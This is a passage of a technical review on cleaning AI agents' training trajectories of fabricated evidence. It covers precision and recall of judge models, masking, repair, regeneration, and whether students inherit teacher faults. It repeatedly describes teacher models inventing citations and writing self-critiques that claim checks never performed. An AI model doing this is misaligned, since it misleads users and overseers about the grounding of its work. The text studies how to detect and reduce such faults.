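$$p = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

| Check on HotpotQA | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate (calculated) | F6 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 54.8% | 100% | 100% | 97.8 |
| GraphRail, 4 billion parameters | 58.1% | 96.0% | 84% | 94.3 |
| IBM Granite, 8 billion | 73.9% | 63.1% | 27% | 63.4 |
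| Self-RAG, 7 billion | 66.5% | 60.9% | 37% | 61.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8% | 56.2% | 14% | 56.7 |

GraphRail finds nearly all of the faulty trajectories, but it also flags 84 percent of the sound ones. Its precision is only 3.3 points higher than if it flagged everything. GPT-4.1-mini misses almost half of the faulty trajectories, but most of those it flags are faulty.

Jeon, Yoo and Lee's main measure is the F6 score, which combines precision and recall but gives far more weight to recall. GraphRail beats every model judge in the paper on this measure, but flagging everything would score even higher, at 97.8 against GraphRail's 94.3. The same is true for Search-R1 on the other two datasets, where flagging everything would score 99.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 99.8 on MuSiQue, while the 4-billion-parameter GraphRail scored 90.7 and 98.4. The F6 score is therefore a poor guide for someone who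 wants to keep the sound trajectories.

GraphRail's verdicts vary little between runs. Over five runs with random variation in the model's output, its recall had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, compared with 8.1 for Self-RAG. This stability helps when comparing batches, but it doesn't make the verdicts more accurate.

The human labels cover failed searches, questions broken down incorrectly and garbled output, as well as unsupported claims. Most of the faulty trajectories ended in wrong answers, so an answer filter would have removed them.

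The false-positive rates carry over to Search-R1's accepted trajectories, because all 226 sound trajectories had correct answers. The recall figures may not carry over, because only 55 of the 274 faulty trajectories had correct answers. GraphRail missed 11 faulty trajectories, so it caught at least 44 of these 55. GPT-4.1-mini missed 120, and the published figures don't show how many of those had correct answers. Its recall on accepted trajectories could be much lower than 56.2 percent, especially if it tends to approve claims that match facts in its training data.

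GPT-4.1-mini is also much weaker than the best judges available now. It wrote an average of only 53 tokens per trajectory, so it gave a short verdict rather than a detailed account of each claim. A current model that judged the claims one at a time might do much better.

### What this means for 10,000 trajectories

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 accepted trajectories, of which 20 percent are faulty. That is close to the share for Search-R1 on HotpotQA, where 55 of the 281 trajectories with correct answers had an error. Suppose also that both checks have the same recall and false-positive rates as they did on all 500 trajectories.

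| | GPT-4.1-mini | GraphRail |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty trajectories kept, of 2,000 | about 880 | 80 |
| Sound trajectories kept, of 8,000 | about 6,860 | about 1,280 |
| Total kept | about 7,740 | about 1,360 |
| Faulty share of what remains | 11% | 6% |

GPT-4.1-mini roughly halves the share of faulty trajectories and keeps most of the data. GraphRail cuts that share to 6 percent but throws away 84 percent of the sound trajectories. It removes about 800 more faulty trajectories than GPT-4.1-mini does, but also about 5,600 more sound ones, or seven sound ones for each additional faulty one.

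That loss could be acceptable if the developer has far more trajectories than the student needs, but not if each one took a long and expensive search to produce. GraphRail may also discard some kinds of sound trajectories more than others, such as those that require inference or use unusual wording. The remaining 1,360 would then be a smaller and narrower sample of the teacher's work.

Neither check produces a clean set. Even after GraphRail, about one trajectory in 17 is still faulty.

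### Estimating the true rate from the flagged rate

The share of trajectories that a check flags can be a misleading estimate of the share that are faulty, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed faults. If $f$ is the true share, the expected flagged share $q$ is

$$q = fR + (1 - f)p$$

Solving for $f$ gives

$$f = \frac{q - p}{R - p}$$

In the example, GPT-4.1-mini flags 22.6 percent of the trajectories. Its recall is 56.2 percent and its false-positive rate is 14.2 percent, so the formula gives $(0.226 - 0.142)/(0.562 - 0.142) = 0.20$, which is the correct share.

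A hand-read sample already gives a direct estimate for the set it comes from. The formula is useful for later batches from the same teacher, because the developer can run the check on each batch without reading a new sample.

The estimate depends on how accurately both rates are measured, and it is most reliable when recall is much higher than the false-positive rate. For GPT-4.1-mini, an error of one percentage point in the flagged share changes the estimate by about 2.4 points. For GraphRail, whose two rates are only 12 points apart, the same error changes it by about 8 points.

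The rates can also change with the agent. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini's recall was 56.2 percent for Search-R1, 38.1 percent for an agent using the ReAct framework, and 31.8 percent for ReSearch, another trained search agent. A developer should therefore measure both rates on the teacher's own trajectories, and again after changing the teacher, its tools or the type of question. If the formula gives a negative share, the measured false-positive rate is probably too high for the new batch, although this can also happen by chance when faults are rare.

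### Agreement with people

Rosset and colleagues compare an automatic verifier with people. Their Universal Verifier evaluates agents that shop, book and look things up on websites. It judges separately whether the agent achieved the user's goal (the outcome) and how well it carried out the task (the process). An agent that makes no mistakes but gets stuck at a login page can pass on process and fail on outcome.

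On 140 trajectories labelled by in-house experts, the verifier's process verdicts agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.59. Its developer had used the same trajectories to refine the verifier, so this figure may be too high. On another 106 trajectories, labelled by outside annotators, the kappa was 0.43.

The outside annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their kappa was 0.45 when they gave a yes or no on process, and 0.36 when the researchers converted their numerical scores to pass or fail. The verifier therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but when careful readers disagree this often, matching their labels doesn't prove that a verdict is right.

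Part of the problem is that "process" covers many things, including product choice, search filters and the amount of effort. Zhan and colleagues' annotators answered narrower questions and agreed much more closely. For a training set, a question such as "does any earlier passage give this date?" is likely to produce more reliable labels than "was this good research?"

After giving their own verdicts, the outside annotators saw the verifier's reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 25 process verdicts, 21 of them to agree with failures the verifier had reported. The annotators must have overlooked some of these failures at first, since they described several such cases afterwards. Other changes may reflect a tendency to trust the verifier.

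Rosset and colleagues also tested a newer model in an older judge, the one from WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents. On the in-house process labels, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised recall, the share of bad trajectories the judge caught, from 48 to 90 percent. But the false-positive rate, the share of good trajectories it rejected, also rose, from 31 to 49 percent. Rosset and colleagues use "false positive" for a failed trajectory that the verifier passes, so the rates here are converted from theirs. The newer model was much stricter and only somewhat better at telling good trajectories from bad ones.

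The Universal Verifier, using the same GPT-5.2, had a recall of 96 percent and a false-positive rate of 24 percent. It breaks each task into criteria and selects the most relevant screenshots for each. This suggests that giving a judge small questions with the right evidence can matter as much as using a newer model. Even so, that false-positive rate would let many bad records into a large training set.

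### Finding the faulty step

Flagging a trajectory is easier than finding where it went wrong. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues gave 13 language models 693 trajectories from seven agent frameworks, 443 of which contained hallucinations by their definition, and asked them to identify the step responsible. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found it in 41.1 percent of cases, compared with 8.7 percent for random guessing.

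Errors in tool use, which include missing calls, wrong arguments and unnecessary calls, were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models found the right step in 11.6 percent of these cases on average, and the best model in 19.4 percent. Human annotators did much better, agreeing on the responsible step in 77.9 percent of cases overall and 85.4 percent on tool-use tasks before they discussed their differences. A missing call leaves no text for a language model to notice, but checking the log can reveal it directly.

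These figures may be too pessimistic for ordinary trajectories, because Liu and colleagues removed the cases on which four language models fully agreed, which left the harder ones. They also removed trajectories with only one or two valid steps.

The benchmark's definition of the responsible step is a more serious obstacle to using its results for training data. That step is the earliest one whose correction would turn a wrong final answer into a right one. Accepted trajectories have no such step, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a model would find invented sources in them.

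Its results on length and prompting are still useful. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3 percent of trajectories with up to five steps, but in only 23.9 percent of those with 11 or more. Many browsing trajectories have far more than 11 steps. Showing GPT-5 the trajectory one step at a time, and stopping at the first error it reported, raised its overall accuracy from 32.7 to 42.7 percent but used about 25,000 tokens per trajectory instead of 7,400.

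## Dropping, masking, regenerating or preventing

A developer who drops every flagged trajectory doesn't need to know which step was faulty. The other treatments keep or replace part of the record, so most of them depend on finding the faulty sentence.

### Dropping

Dropping a flagged record needs no further model calls, and nothing from the record reaches the student. But it disproportionately removes long trajectories, because they contain more claims and so have more chances to contain a fault or set off a false alarm.

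Suppose 70 percent of the accepted trajectories are short, with 20 claims each, and 30 percent are long, with 100 claims each. As in the earlier sampling example, 4 percent of the short ones and 18 percent of the long ones are faulty. Dropping every trajectory that fails a perfect check would reduce the long trajectories' share of the set from 30 to 27 percent. If the check also wrongly fails 1 percent of sound claims, the long trajectories' share falls to 14 percent, with most of the drop due to false alarms.

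Hard questions are also the most likely to disappear from the data altogether. If a check flags 30 percent of trajectories at random, a question with four accepted trajectories loses all of them less than 1 percent of the time, but a question the teacher solved only once disappears 30 percent of the time. *MMSearch-OPD* (2026), which trains agents to search with text and images, samples successful trajectories across questions of different difficulty so that easy ones don't dominate. Sampling this way after dropping flagged trajectories would restore some of the balance, if the hard questions still have any trajectories.

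The order of the filters also matters. *HyperEyes* (2026), which also concerns image and text search, keeps the shortest successful trajectory for each question and then discards those with ungrounded reasoning. Together, the two steps yield 30,000 trajectories from 271,000 questions. But a teacher that answers from memory needs few searches, so the shortest successful trajectory may well be ungrounded, and the first filter will already have removed the longer, sounder one. It would be safer to check the evidence before selecting for length.

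### Masking

Masking sets $m_i$ to 0 for the tokens of a faulty step, just as ordinary training does for tool output.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, tested this on agents that fix software bugs. To use failed trajectories instead of throwing them away, they took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed trajectories and had Claude Sonnet 4 label each step as good, unnecessary or harmful, without telling it which attempts had succeeded. Labelling 5,000 trajectories cost 660 dollars, or about 13 cents each. In the main version, they masked harmful steps only in the failed trajectories. The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, then attempted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, seven times.

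| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.0% |
| Successful and failed trajectories, no masking | 28.5% |
| Successful trajectories only | 30.9% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
| Both, with harmful steps masked in all of them | 29.4% |

Masking the failed trajectories raised the score by 3.7 points when the same 10,000 trajectories were used. The masked version scored 1.3 points higher than training on successes alone (95 percent interval 0.4 to 2.3), but it also had twice as many trajectories.

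The last row is the most relevant here, because an answer filter keeps only successful trajectories. The critic flagged 4.1 percent of the steps in successful trajectories as harmful, and masking them lowered the score by 2.8 points. Some of that drop may be chance, since students trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. The critic was also unreliable. On 444 steps labelled by hand, it found only 28 percent of the harmful ones, and 40 percent of the steps it flagged were not harmful. Its instructions defined a step as harmful if it strayed from the shortest correct path, which could include a lot of reasonable exploration.

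An invented address is a much clearer target. *SWE-Lego* (2026), another method for fixing software issues, uses a program to find error messages in the terminal output and mask the agent's steps that caused them, unless the errors came from running tests or reproducing the bug. This raised performance by more than 2 points. A log check could flag steps in browsing trajectories in a similar way, although neither experiment measured invented evidence.

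In *Iris*, Liu, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mask turns in a teacher's web-browsing trajectories. After the trajectories are filtered by answer, a judge reads each turn with the question, the reference answer and a fixed window of neighbouring turns, and decides whether to keep or mask it. The judge looks for problems such as redundant searches, invented tool names and reasoning that doesn't match the action.

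This design would miss much fabricated evidence. A judge with a short window can't tell whether the teacher opened a page 40 turns earlier, and a judge given the reference answer may accept 1931 without checking for a source. *Iris* also masks at most 10 percent of a trajectory's turns. The bridge record has only three teacher turns, so not even one could be masked. The paper doesn't compare training with and without the mask, so the mask's effect is unknown.

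### When later steps rely on a masked claim

Masked text stays in the context, so the student still trains on whatever the teacher wrote next. This can be useful when the later text corrects a mistake. *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026) trains an agent to find the relevant part of a long video, using trajectories that include deliberate wrong turns. The loss excludes the wrong turn but includes the step that backs out of it. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) also masks a wrong first answer and trains only on the critique and revision that follow.

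The teacher may never correct the invention in an accepted browsing trajectory. Suppose the bridge record continued after $r_3$ with "Since the Courier confirms 1931, I'll look for the engineer in charge that year." If the developer masks only $r_3$, this sentence stays in the loss and trains the student to treat its own earlier statement, which no tool returned, as evidence.

Masking a fabricated or unsupported statement also requires masking every later statement that depends on it, directly or indirectly. A claim check that accepts only tool output as evidence should already flag these. If the final answer has to be masked too, the record can train an agent to search but not to answer, and dropping it loses little.

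Masking also keeps the student from training on the false cross-check without giving it an example of what an honest teacher would have written instead. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* addresses a similar problem with a different fault. Its student sometimes repeated a tool call that had returned nothing, so the team inserted such repeated calls into training trajectories, followed by the system's rejection message. They masked the inserted calls and trained the student on the recovery. A developer could construct similar examples in which the teacher withdraws a masked false claim and opens the page, but none of these papers tests that.

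### Repairing

Repair replaces the faulty text, usually with text from a language model. It can supply the honest sentence that masking leaves out, but it can also introduce new fabrications, especially if the repairer knows the reference answer.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *HEAL*, measured this risk in mathematics. Their teacher, Qwen3-32B, first tried each competition problem 30 times. When it solved a problem at most once, they searched the first third of some of its failed attempts for the step where its uncertainty rose most. The teacher then continued from just before that step with the reference answer in its prompt. They also gave it the answer from the start on a wider group of hard problems.

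A teacher that has the answer can write towards it without deriving it. To find such shortcuts, Zhang and colleagues calculate a ratio for each step $s_t$:

$$R_t = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(s_t \mid q, s_{<t})}{\mathrm{NLL}(a \mid q, s_{\le t}) + \epsilon}$$

The numerator, perplexity, measures how improbable the step is under the teacher. The denominator measures the teacher's uncertainty about the reference answer $a$ after that step, with a small constant $\epsilon$ added to avoid division by zero. The ratio is high when an improbable step leaves the teacher with little uncertainty about the answer. Each trajectory's score is its highest ratio, ignoring the last two steps, and the filter discards the 20 percent of trajectories with the highest scores.

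GPT-5.4 then judged 30 random trajectories from each group. "Problematic" means that the reasoning was invalid or relied on the supplied answer.

| Trajectories | Problematic, of 30 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts with correct answers | 1 |
| Answer supplied from the start, before filtering | 5 |
| Answer supplied from the start, after filtering | 2 |
| Repaired partway through, before filtering | 8 |
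| Repaired partway through, after filtering | 3 |
| Discarded by the filter | 17 |

The filter seems to help, but the samples are small. The 95 percent interval for repaired trajectories runs from 14 to 45 percent before filtering and from 4 to 26 percent after it. The filter also discarded 30 trajectories, 13 of which were acceptable.

In mathematics, the judge can follow the whole derivation in the text. In browsing, a repairer given "1931" could write a smooth explanation leading to that year, and the judge would need the tool log to discover that no source gave it. The ratio would also need to change for browsing, because opening the right page legitimately makes the answer almost certain.

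Hiding the reference answer from the repairer is safer. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), which concerns scientific agents, replaces a flawed argument with a short reflection that reopens the decision, and forbids the rewriter to name or select an answer. The tool log must also stay fixed, because a rewriter that can edit the log can make any citation look genuine. *MindForge* (2026) follows this rule for software agents. After removing a malformed tool call, it rewrites only the reasoning that referred to the resulting error and leaves the remaining actions and outputs unchanged.

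Dou, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *EvoIn* that careful rewriting can work for a related fault. They collected trajectories from a model that had extra instructions for reading long documents, then trained the same model to work without them. The raw trajectories often cited these instructions, for example by calling an action mandatory under "step 0". A second model rewrote such passages. A program then replayed the tool calls, checked for leftover references and allowed one further repair. A final check tested whether the visible evidence supported the answer.

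On benchmarks outside the training data, the model trained on rewritten trajectories got 28.2 percent of tasks fully right, compared with 19.7 percent for the model trained on raw trajectories from the same tasks. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) also scores repaired tool-use trajectories again before training on them. Repaired browsing trajectories need to be rechecked too, and rerunning the log check takes almost no compute.

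Deleting unsupported claims can leave a useless answer. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, a model rewrote human operators' replies to keep only supported claims. A student model trained on these replies met the customer's need in 55.2 percent of cases, compared with 80.4 percent for one trained on filtered teacher trajectories. The team did not check whether the rewritten replies were still useful, and some of the deleted claims may have been essential.

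### Regenerating

Regenerating keeps the question and draws new attempts until one passes both the answer filter and the evidence check. If a share $a$ of attempts passes both, this takes $1/a$ attempts on average. If the teacher answers a question correctly 40 percent of the time and 80 percent of those correct attempts pass the evidence check, it takes about three attempts. With rates of 5 and 50 percent, it takes 40.

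Some questions may never yield a usable attempt. The teacher in *HEAL* failed to solve about 13 percent of the hard problems from a recent competition in 64 tries. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 30 ordinary attempts per problem to 260, the average score of a 14-billion-parameter student rose only from 49.3 to 51.1 percent. The student reached 58.9 percent with the full *HEAL* method, although that method also trains on the data in stages of increasing difficulty.

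Repeated attempts also give faulty evidence more chances to get past an imperfect check. Suppose that 10 percent of correct attempts contain faulty evidence on 800 questions, and 90 percent do on another 200 where good sources are hard to find. The check catches 60 percent of faulty attempts and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. If the developer draws one correct attempt per question and drops the flagged ones, 770 trajectories remain and 14 percent of them are faulty. If the developer instead redraws until every question has a trajectory that passes, the faulty share rises to 20 percent.

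The increase comes from the 200 difficult questions. Dropping removes more than half of them, but redrawing keeps them all, and four in five of their accepted trajectories are still faulty. Limiting the number of attempts would remedy this. If the check rejects several correct answers in a row for the same question, the evidence may not be available to the teacher, and the question should be dropped.

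Regeneration can start partway through a record. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train small reasoning models, keeps the steps before the first unfaithful one and samples a new continuation from there. A browsing teacher could likewise keep its sound searches and continue from the last step before the fault. This works best with a fixed offline collection, because live pages may have changed since the first attempt.

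### Preventing the fault at the teacher

Instructions to the teacher can reduce the number of bad trajectories before any filter runs. Son and colleagues wrote a prompt that required the teacher to attempt the stated mathematics problem and identify any steps it couldn't resolve. On the 500 problems they gave to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the prompt cut the share of responses with fabricated citations from 38 to 7 percent and the share that never attempted the problem from 22 percent to zero.

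That is a large effect for such a small change, but the model had no search tools. Part of the drop may also come from citing less, because the prompt steered the model away from surveying known results. A research agent has to cite sources, so it can't avoid false citations by citing less. Even at 7 percent, 10,000 responses would include about 700 with fabricated citations.

Son and colleagues also screened the trajectories for listed phrases, including "paper" and "journal". If the teacher model browses, this screen would mostly catch legitimate citations.

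A second kind of instruction is for the teacher to criticise its own work. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, GPT-5.5 drafts a reply to a customer, checks it against the retrieved evidence and the response rules, and then writes a final version. GPT-5.5 was also the judge, and it flagged text answers for broken response rules as well as unsupported claims. Over three runs, the checking step cut the share of text answers flagged from 17.5 to 15.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.6 to 3.3 points for the reduction. The share of cases in which the agent met the customer's need also fell, from 86.0 to 82.9 percent.

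Better access to evidence didn't help much either. Putting the entire knowledge base into the teacher's context lowered the flagged share only to 17.1 percent.

A self-critique can itself describe a check that never happened. The teacher writes it without calling a tool, and can write "every claim is supported by the retrieved pages" whether or not it compared anything. In the bridge record, a critique stating that the date matched the archive's records would add another false statement. If most critiques in the training set approve the draft, the student can lower its loss by learning to always approve.

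The log check can't test such a general approval, but the developer can make the critique testable by requiring a step number and a short quotation for each claim. The developer can also use the critique while generating the trajectory, then leave the draft and critique out of the training text.

A program can also check the teacher's answer before accepting it. The customer-support system rejects invalid tool calls and badly formed final outputs, and sends back a short explanation so the model can try again. The same mechanism could reject an answer that cites the archive page if the teacher never opened it, and explain why. The teacher could then open the page or remove the citation. This adds at most a few turns, but the teacher may open the page only to satisfy the rule, so someone still has to check that the page supports the claim. The rejected answer should be masked or removed before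 training.

### What remains of the bridge record

In the table, "the research" means the teacher's search, its visit to the history society's page and the reasoning before each call.

| Treatment | Text the student trains on |
|---|---|
| Drop | nothing |
| Mask the false cross-check and the two false citations | the research, then "The bridge opened in 1931." |
| Mask every faulty sentence | the research, with no answer |
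| Repair from the log alone | the research, then "Work began in the spring of 1928, but I found no opening date." |
| Repair with the reference answer visible | the research, then perhaps "Construction took three years, so the bridge opened in 1931." |
| Regenerate from $r_3$ | the research, then new steps that open the archive page and, if it gives the date, cite it |
| Add a self-critique without a log check | possibly the original text, with "I have checked every claim against my sources." |
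| Return the answer to the teacher | the research, then a visit to the archive page and a corrected answer |

Masking only the fabricated evidence is a poor choice here because the student would still train on stating a year immediately after reading a page that doesn't include it. The repair with the reference answer visible is no better, because the log doesn't include how long construction took.

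The repair made from the log alone is honest, but an answer filter would reject it because it gives no year. A developer who wants the student to say when it hasn't found something needs a separate rule for keeping such answers. The developer should probably also limit their number so that the student doesn't learn to stop searching early.

If the history society's page had given 1931, the answer would have a real source, and the developer could easily repair the record by deleting the cross-check and the two false citations and citing that page instead. Masking is more useful when the false statement comes midway through a long trajectory and nothing later depends on it. When the log doesn't support the answer at all, as in the actual bridge record, the developer should regenerate from the last sound step and drop the question if several attempts fail.

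## What the student takes over, and how to test it

Every remedy for a bad record means losing trajectories, making more model calls or spending time reading, so it is worthwhile only if the student would otherwise learn the fault. A developer can't tell from the training loss how often the finished student will invent a citation. To find out, someone has to train students on data with and without the fault and compare what they write. One experiment in customer support comes close to this.

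### A filtered and an unfiltered student

The agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* answers questions about a bank's referral programme. It can look up the customer's records and search a small knowledge base. It then writes an answer, asks a question, hands the customer to a human operator, or exits and returns the conversation to general routing.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on trajectories that a teacher model, GPT-5.5, produced from logged conversations. They trained one student on all the complete trajectories. For another, a GPT-5.5 judge first removed every trajectory whose text answer contained an unsupported claim, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. Both students had the same starting model, training procedure and test.

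The test used 500 conversations that the bank's older bot had failed to close. The same GPT-5.5 judge flagged faulty text answers, and another GPT-5.5 judge decided whether each response met the customer's need.

| Agent | Text answers flagged | Conversations with a text answer | Customer's need met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B before training | 68.6% | 72.3% | 89.0% |
| Teacher, with self-critique | 15.8% | 70.9% | 82.9% |
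| Student, unfiltered data | 19.5% | 70.5% | 78.3% |
| Student, filtered data | 13.6% | 60.2% | 80.4% |
| Student, random half of the unfiltered data | 27.4% | 51.9% | 73.7% |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 8.6% | 88.9% | 71.5% |

The unfiltered student had a higher share of flagged answers than its teacher, and the filtered student had a slightly lower one. Taken at face value, these results mean that the student picks up the teacher's bad answers, and that removing them lowers its share of flagged answers by 5.9 points.

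### How much of the gain comes from the filter

GPT-5.5 wrote the trajectories, chose which ones to keep and scored the students. A student trained only on answers that GPT-5.5 accepts may learn to satisfy GPT-5.5 as a judge. Any fault that GPT-5.5 misses will stay in the training data and go undetected in the test.

The judge misses some errors. The team compared it with human assessors on 1,025 answers. The judge flagged 74 percent of the answers in which at least one assessor had found an error, and 83 percent of its flags were on such answers. The assessors had fuller customer records and somewhat different criteria, which explains many of the disagreements. But when the team read through the disagreements, it found 103 substantive errors that the judge had missed.

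Three other judge models scored the filtered student. They flagged between 4.5 and 14.5 percent of its answers, so the absolute rate depends heavily on the judge. None of them scored the unfiltered student, so only GPT-5.5's scores measure the filter's effect.

The filtered student also answered less often. It exited 22.9 percent of conversations, compared with 15.2 percent for the unfiltered student, and asked the customer a question more often. Out of 500 conversations, the unfiltered student gave about 69 flagged answers and 284 unflagged ones, while the filtered student gave about 41 and 260. Filtering therefore reduced flagged answers by about 28 and unflagged answers by about 24.

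If the student gave the same answers as the unfiltered student except for 52 that it withheld, 28 of those 52 would have to be flagged answers to explain the whole improvement. That is over half, whereas about a fifth of the unfiltered student's answers were flagged overall.

This could happen if the filter removed most of the teacher's answers to a certain type of difficult question but kept the exits. The student would then learn to exit when given that type of question. The paper doesn't compare the two students on conversations that both answered, which would show whether the answers themselves improved.

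The change in the training mix seems too small to explain the drop in answers by itself. If the judge flagged the teacher's training answers at the same rate as its test answers, removing the flagged ones would lower the share of text answers in the data from about 71 to 67 percent, but the student's share of text answers fell by ten points. The student's score for meeting the customer's need rose slightly, though, so many of the extra exits and questions may have been appropriate.

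A smaller training set doesn't explain the gain from filtering. Halving the unfiltered data raised the flagged rate from 19.5 to 27.4 percent, so losing data at random seems to hurt. Because the filter probably removed about 11 percent of the trajectories, its benefit might be larger in a comparison with equal amounts of data.

Chance is harder to rule out as an explanation for the 5.9-point gain. Treating each student's answers as one independent sample gives a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 12 points. The team averaged three runs of the test, which should narrow the interval somewhat, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary between separately trained students.

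Another result in the same paper suggests that they could differ a lot. All of these students trained on some synthetic examples in which the agent recovers from repeating a tool call. When the team raised the share of these examples from 2 to 5 percent, the flagged rate fell from 27.2 to 19.5 percent. That drop was larger than the one the filter produced, even though the added examples had nothing to do with unsupported claims. Either the flagged rate is sensitive to many features of the data, or it varies a lot between training runs.

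### Faults that remain after filtering

The judge flagged 13.6 percent of the student's answers, even though the filtered training set contained no answers that the judge had flagged. The student therefore can't have copied these faults from flagged examples.

Some of the filtered student's remaining faults probably come from its starting model, and training didn't fully correct them. The judge flagged 68.6 percent of the student's answers before it had any training. Imitating the teacher removed most of that problem, even without a filter.

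Sound trajectories can also lead to unsupported claims. Suppose the teacher looks up a payment deadline in hundreds of conversations and reports it correctly each time. The student may memorise the deadline and later state it without looking it up, leaving its answer unsupported even though every training example had support. The team suggests this mechanism and illustrates it with a constructed answer that promises a bonus within eight days without any source.

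This is probably less common in web research, where each question tends to concern different facts. But it still means that a student could produce fabricated or unsupported evidence even if its training set contained none.

The human review avoids having GPT-5.5 judge its own influence. During a nine-day trial with real customers, professional assessors reviewed 800 conversations from each agent without knowing which agent they were reading. They checked whether the knowledge-base passages and tool outputs available to the agent supported the facts in its answers. They found unsupported claims in 5.0 percent of the filtered student's answers and 0.6 percent of answers from the agent trained by reinforcement learning.

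The offline judge also applied a narrower label, for claims drawn from outside the evidence, to 6.0 percent of the filtered student's answers and 0.8 percent of the other agent's. These rates are close to the assessors', although the conversations were different. The judge's other flags mostly concern distorted evidence and broken rules. The paper doesn't break down the unfiltered student's flags by type, so the filter may have reduced rule violations more than unsupported claims. The unfiltered student also wasn't in the live trial, so the human review can't confirm that the filter helped.

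The review does show a large difference between the two ways of training. The reinforcement learning agent started from the same untrained model and practised on logged conversations. The core of its reward is

$$p\,(0.3 + 0.7c)$$

where $p$ scores how well the evidence it retrieved supports its claims, and $c$ scores how fully it covers the verified facts in a human operator's reply, with an adjustment for whether it meets the customer's need. An unsupported claim lowers $p$ and therefore the reward. Fine-tuning has no comparable penalty.

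This agent also answered more often than the filtered student, so better grounding doesn't require fewer answers. But it met the customer's need less often, and its grounding depended on the reward. With an earlier reward that used the harmonic mean of $p$ and $c$, the judge flagged 32.5 percent of answers, more than for either student. When the team applied the final method to the filtered student instead of the untrained model, the rate fell from 13.6 to 9.4 percent. Later reinforcement learning can therefore correct some of the faults from imitation, if the reward checks for evidence.

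### A failed run in mathematics

Son and colleagues got a much more dramatic result in an early experiment, when they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on unfiltered responses to research-level mathematics problems. The student produced degenerate text and hallucinations, and scored close to zero on nearly every benchmark. They mention the run but left it out of their results table.

After Son and colleagues changed the teacher's prompt and added a keyword filter, three Qwen3 base models, each fine-tuned on 5,000 of the new trajectories, gained an average of 9.2 points over their starting scores. The researchers suspect that fabricated citations and failures to attempt the problem had contributed to the early collapse.

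The experiment can't separate these causes, because the new prompt reduced both faults at once. The failures to attempt a problem in the unfiltered data could have been enough to make the student perform badly. A model trained on many responses that merely declare a problem open may learn to do the same on a benchmark and score zero, even without inventing citations.

The keyword filter is another difference, since it also targets phrases such as "educated guess" and "it can be shown". If the early run began with the base version of Qwen3-4B, a score near zero may also be only a small decline. That model scored 1.1 percent on AIME, 4.3 percent on questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 8.3 percent on Soohak, a research-level mathematics benchmark.

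A more informative experiment would remove all unfiltered responses that don't attempt the problem but keep the ones with fabricated citations. It would also count fabricated citations in the student's own answers, which Son and colleagues did not do.

Their main experiment suggests that mathematical errors in training data do less damage than one might expect. Two judge models rated only about 4 percent of a sample from the final training set as correct. Training on that set still raised three student models' average score across five benchmarks by 4.0 points.

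### What accuracy hides

Li and colleagues found something similar for web browsing. They trained the same base model with the same settings on three selections of their teacher's trajectories and tested the students on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Training trajectories | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 54.81% |
| Wrong answers only | 55.06% |
| Both | 54.46% |

The differences are too small to rank the three students. Li and colleagues conclude that even failed trajectories teach a student how to search, inspect pages and decide when to stop. Failed trajectories may also offer more practice, since they averaged 71.7 tool calls versus 38.4 for successful ones.

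Students with equal accuracy can still differ in how well they report evidence. Suppose one student cites only pages it has opened, while another invents a web address in a third of its answers. If both give the right answer 55 percent of the time, they get the same benchmark score.

The study by Yen and colleagues gives some reason to expect such a difference here. In that study, agents that gave wrong answers often defended them with unsupported claims. If the teacher in *OpenResearcher* did the same, the student trained on wrong answers had more of these claims in its training data and may make more of them itself. A log check on the three students' test trajectories would be an easy way to find out.

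If accuracy barely depends on which trajectories developers keep, as this result suggests, discarding those with bad evidence may reduce accuracy only slightly, provided that enough varied examples remain. Other features of the data do matter, since accuracy collapsed when the gold documents were missing.

### Tool habits and overconfidence

Other studies examine whether students copy a teacher's behaviour as well as its ability. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compares the actions of coding agents on real software issues. One of the agents, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a student trained on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

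The comparison first measures how often each agent takes each type of action. If $P$ and $Q$ are the resulting distributions for two agents, their Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P) + H(Q)}{2}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the actions are. The divergence is 0 if the agents have identical distributions and 1 if they have no actions in common.

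The divergence between the student and its teacher was 0.25. It was 0.52 between models from the same family but different generations, and 0.53 for one model running in two different agent frameworks. Compared with the other agents, the student and teacher were also both unusually likely to create a file and then immediately run a test, which was the teacher's most distinctive habit.

This is good evidence that the student resembles its teacher, but it comes from only one teacher-student pair. The study doesn't include Qwen2.5-32B, the student's starting model, so it can't show how much of the resemblance came from training on Claude's outputs. Coding also differs from browsing, but if similar habits transfer in browsing, a student whose teacher rarely opens its sources may rarely open them either.

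Oderinwale also measured how precisely the agents' descriptions of their behaviour match their actions. Precision was 62.5 percent for Claude 3.7's descriptions and 62.3 percent when they were shuffled, so this model's accounts were hardly more precise than mismatched ones. Measuring the student's precision in the same way would come closer to testing whether claimed checks transfer, but the paper doesn't report this.

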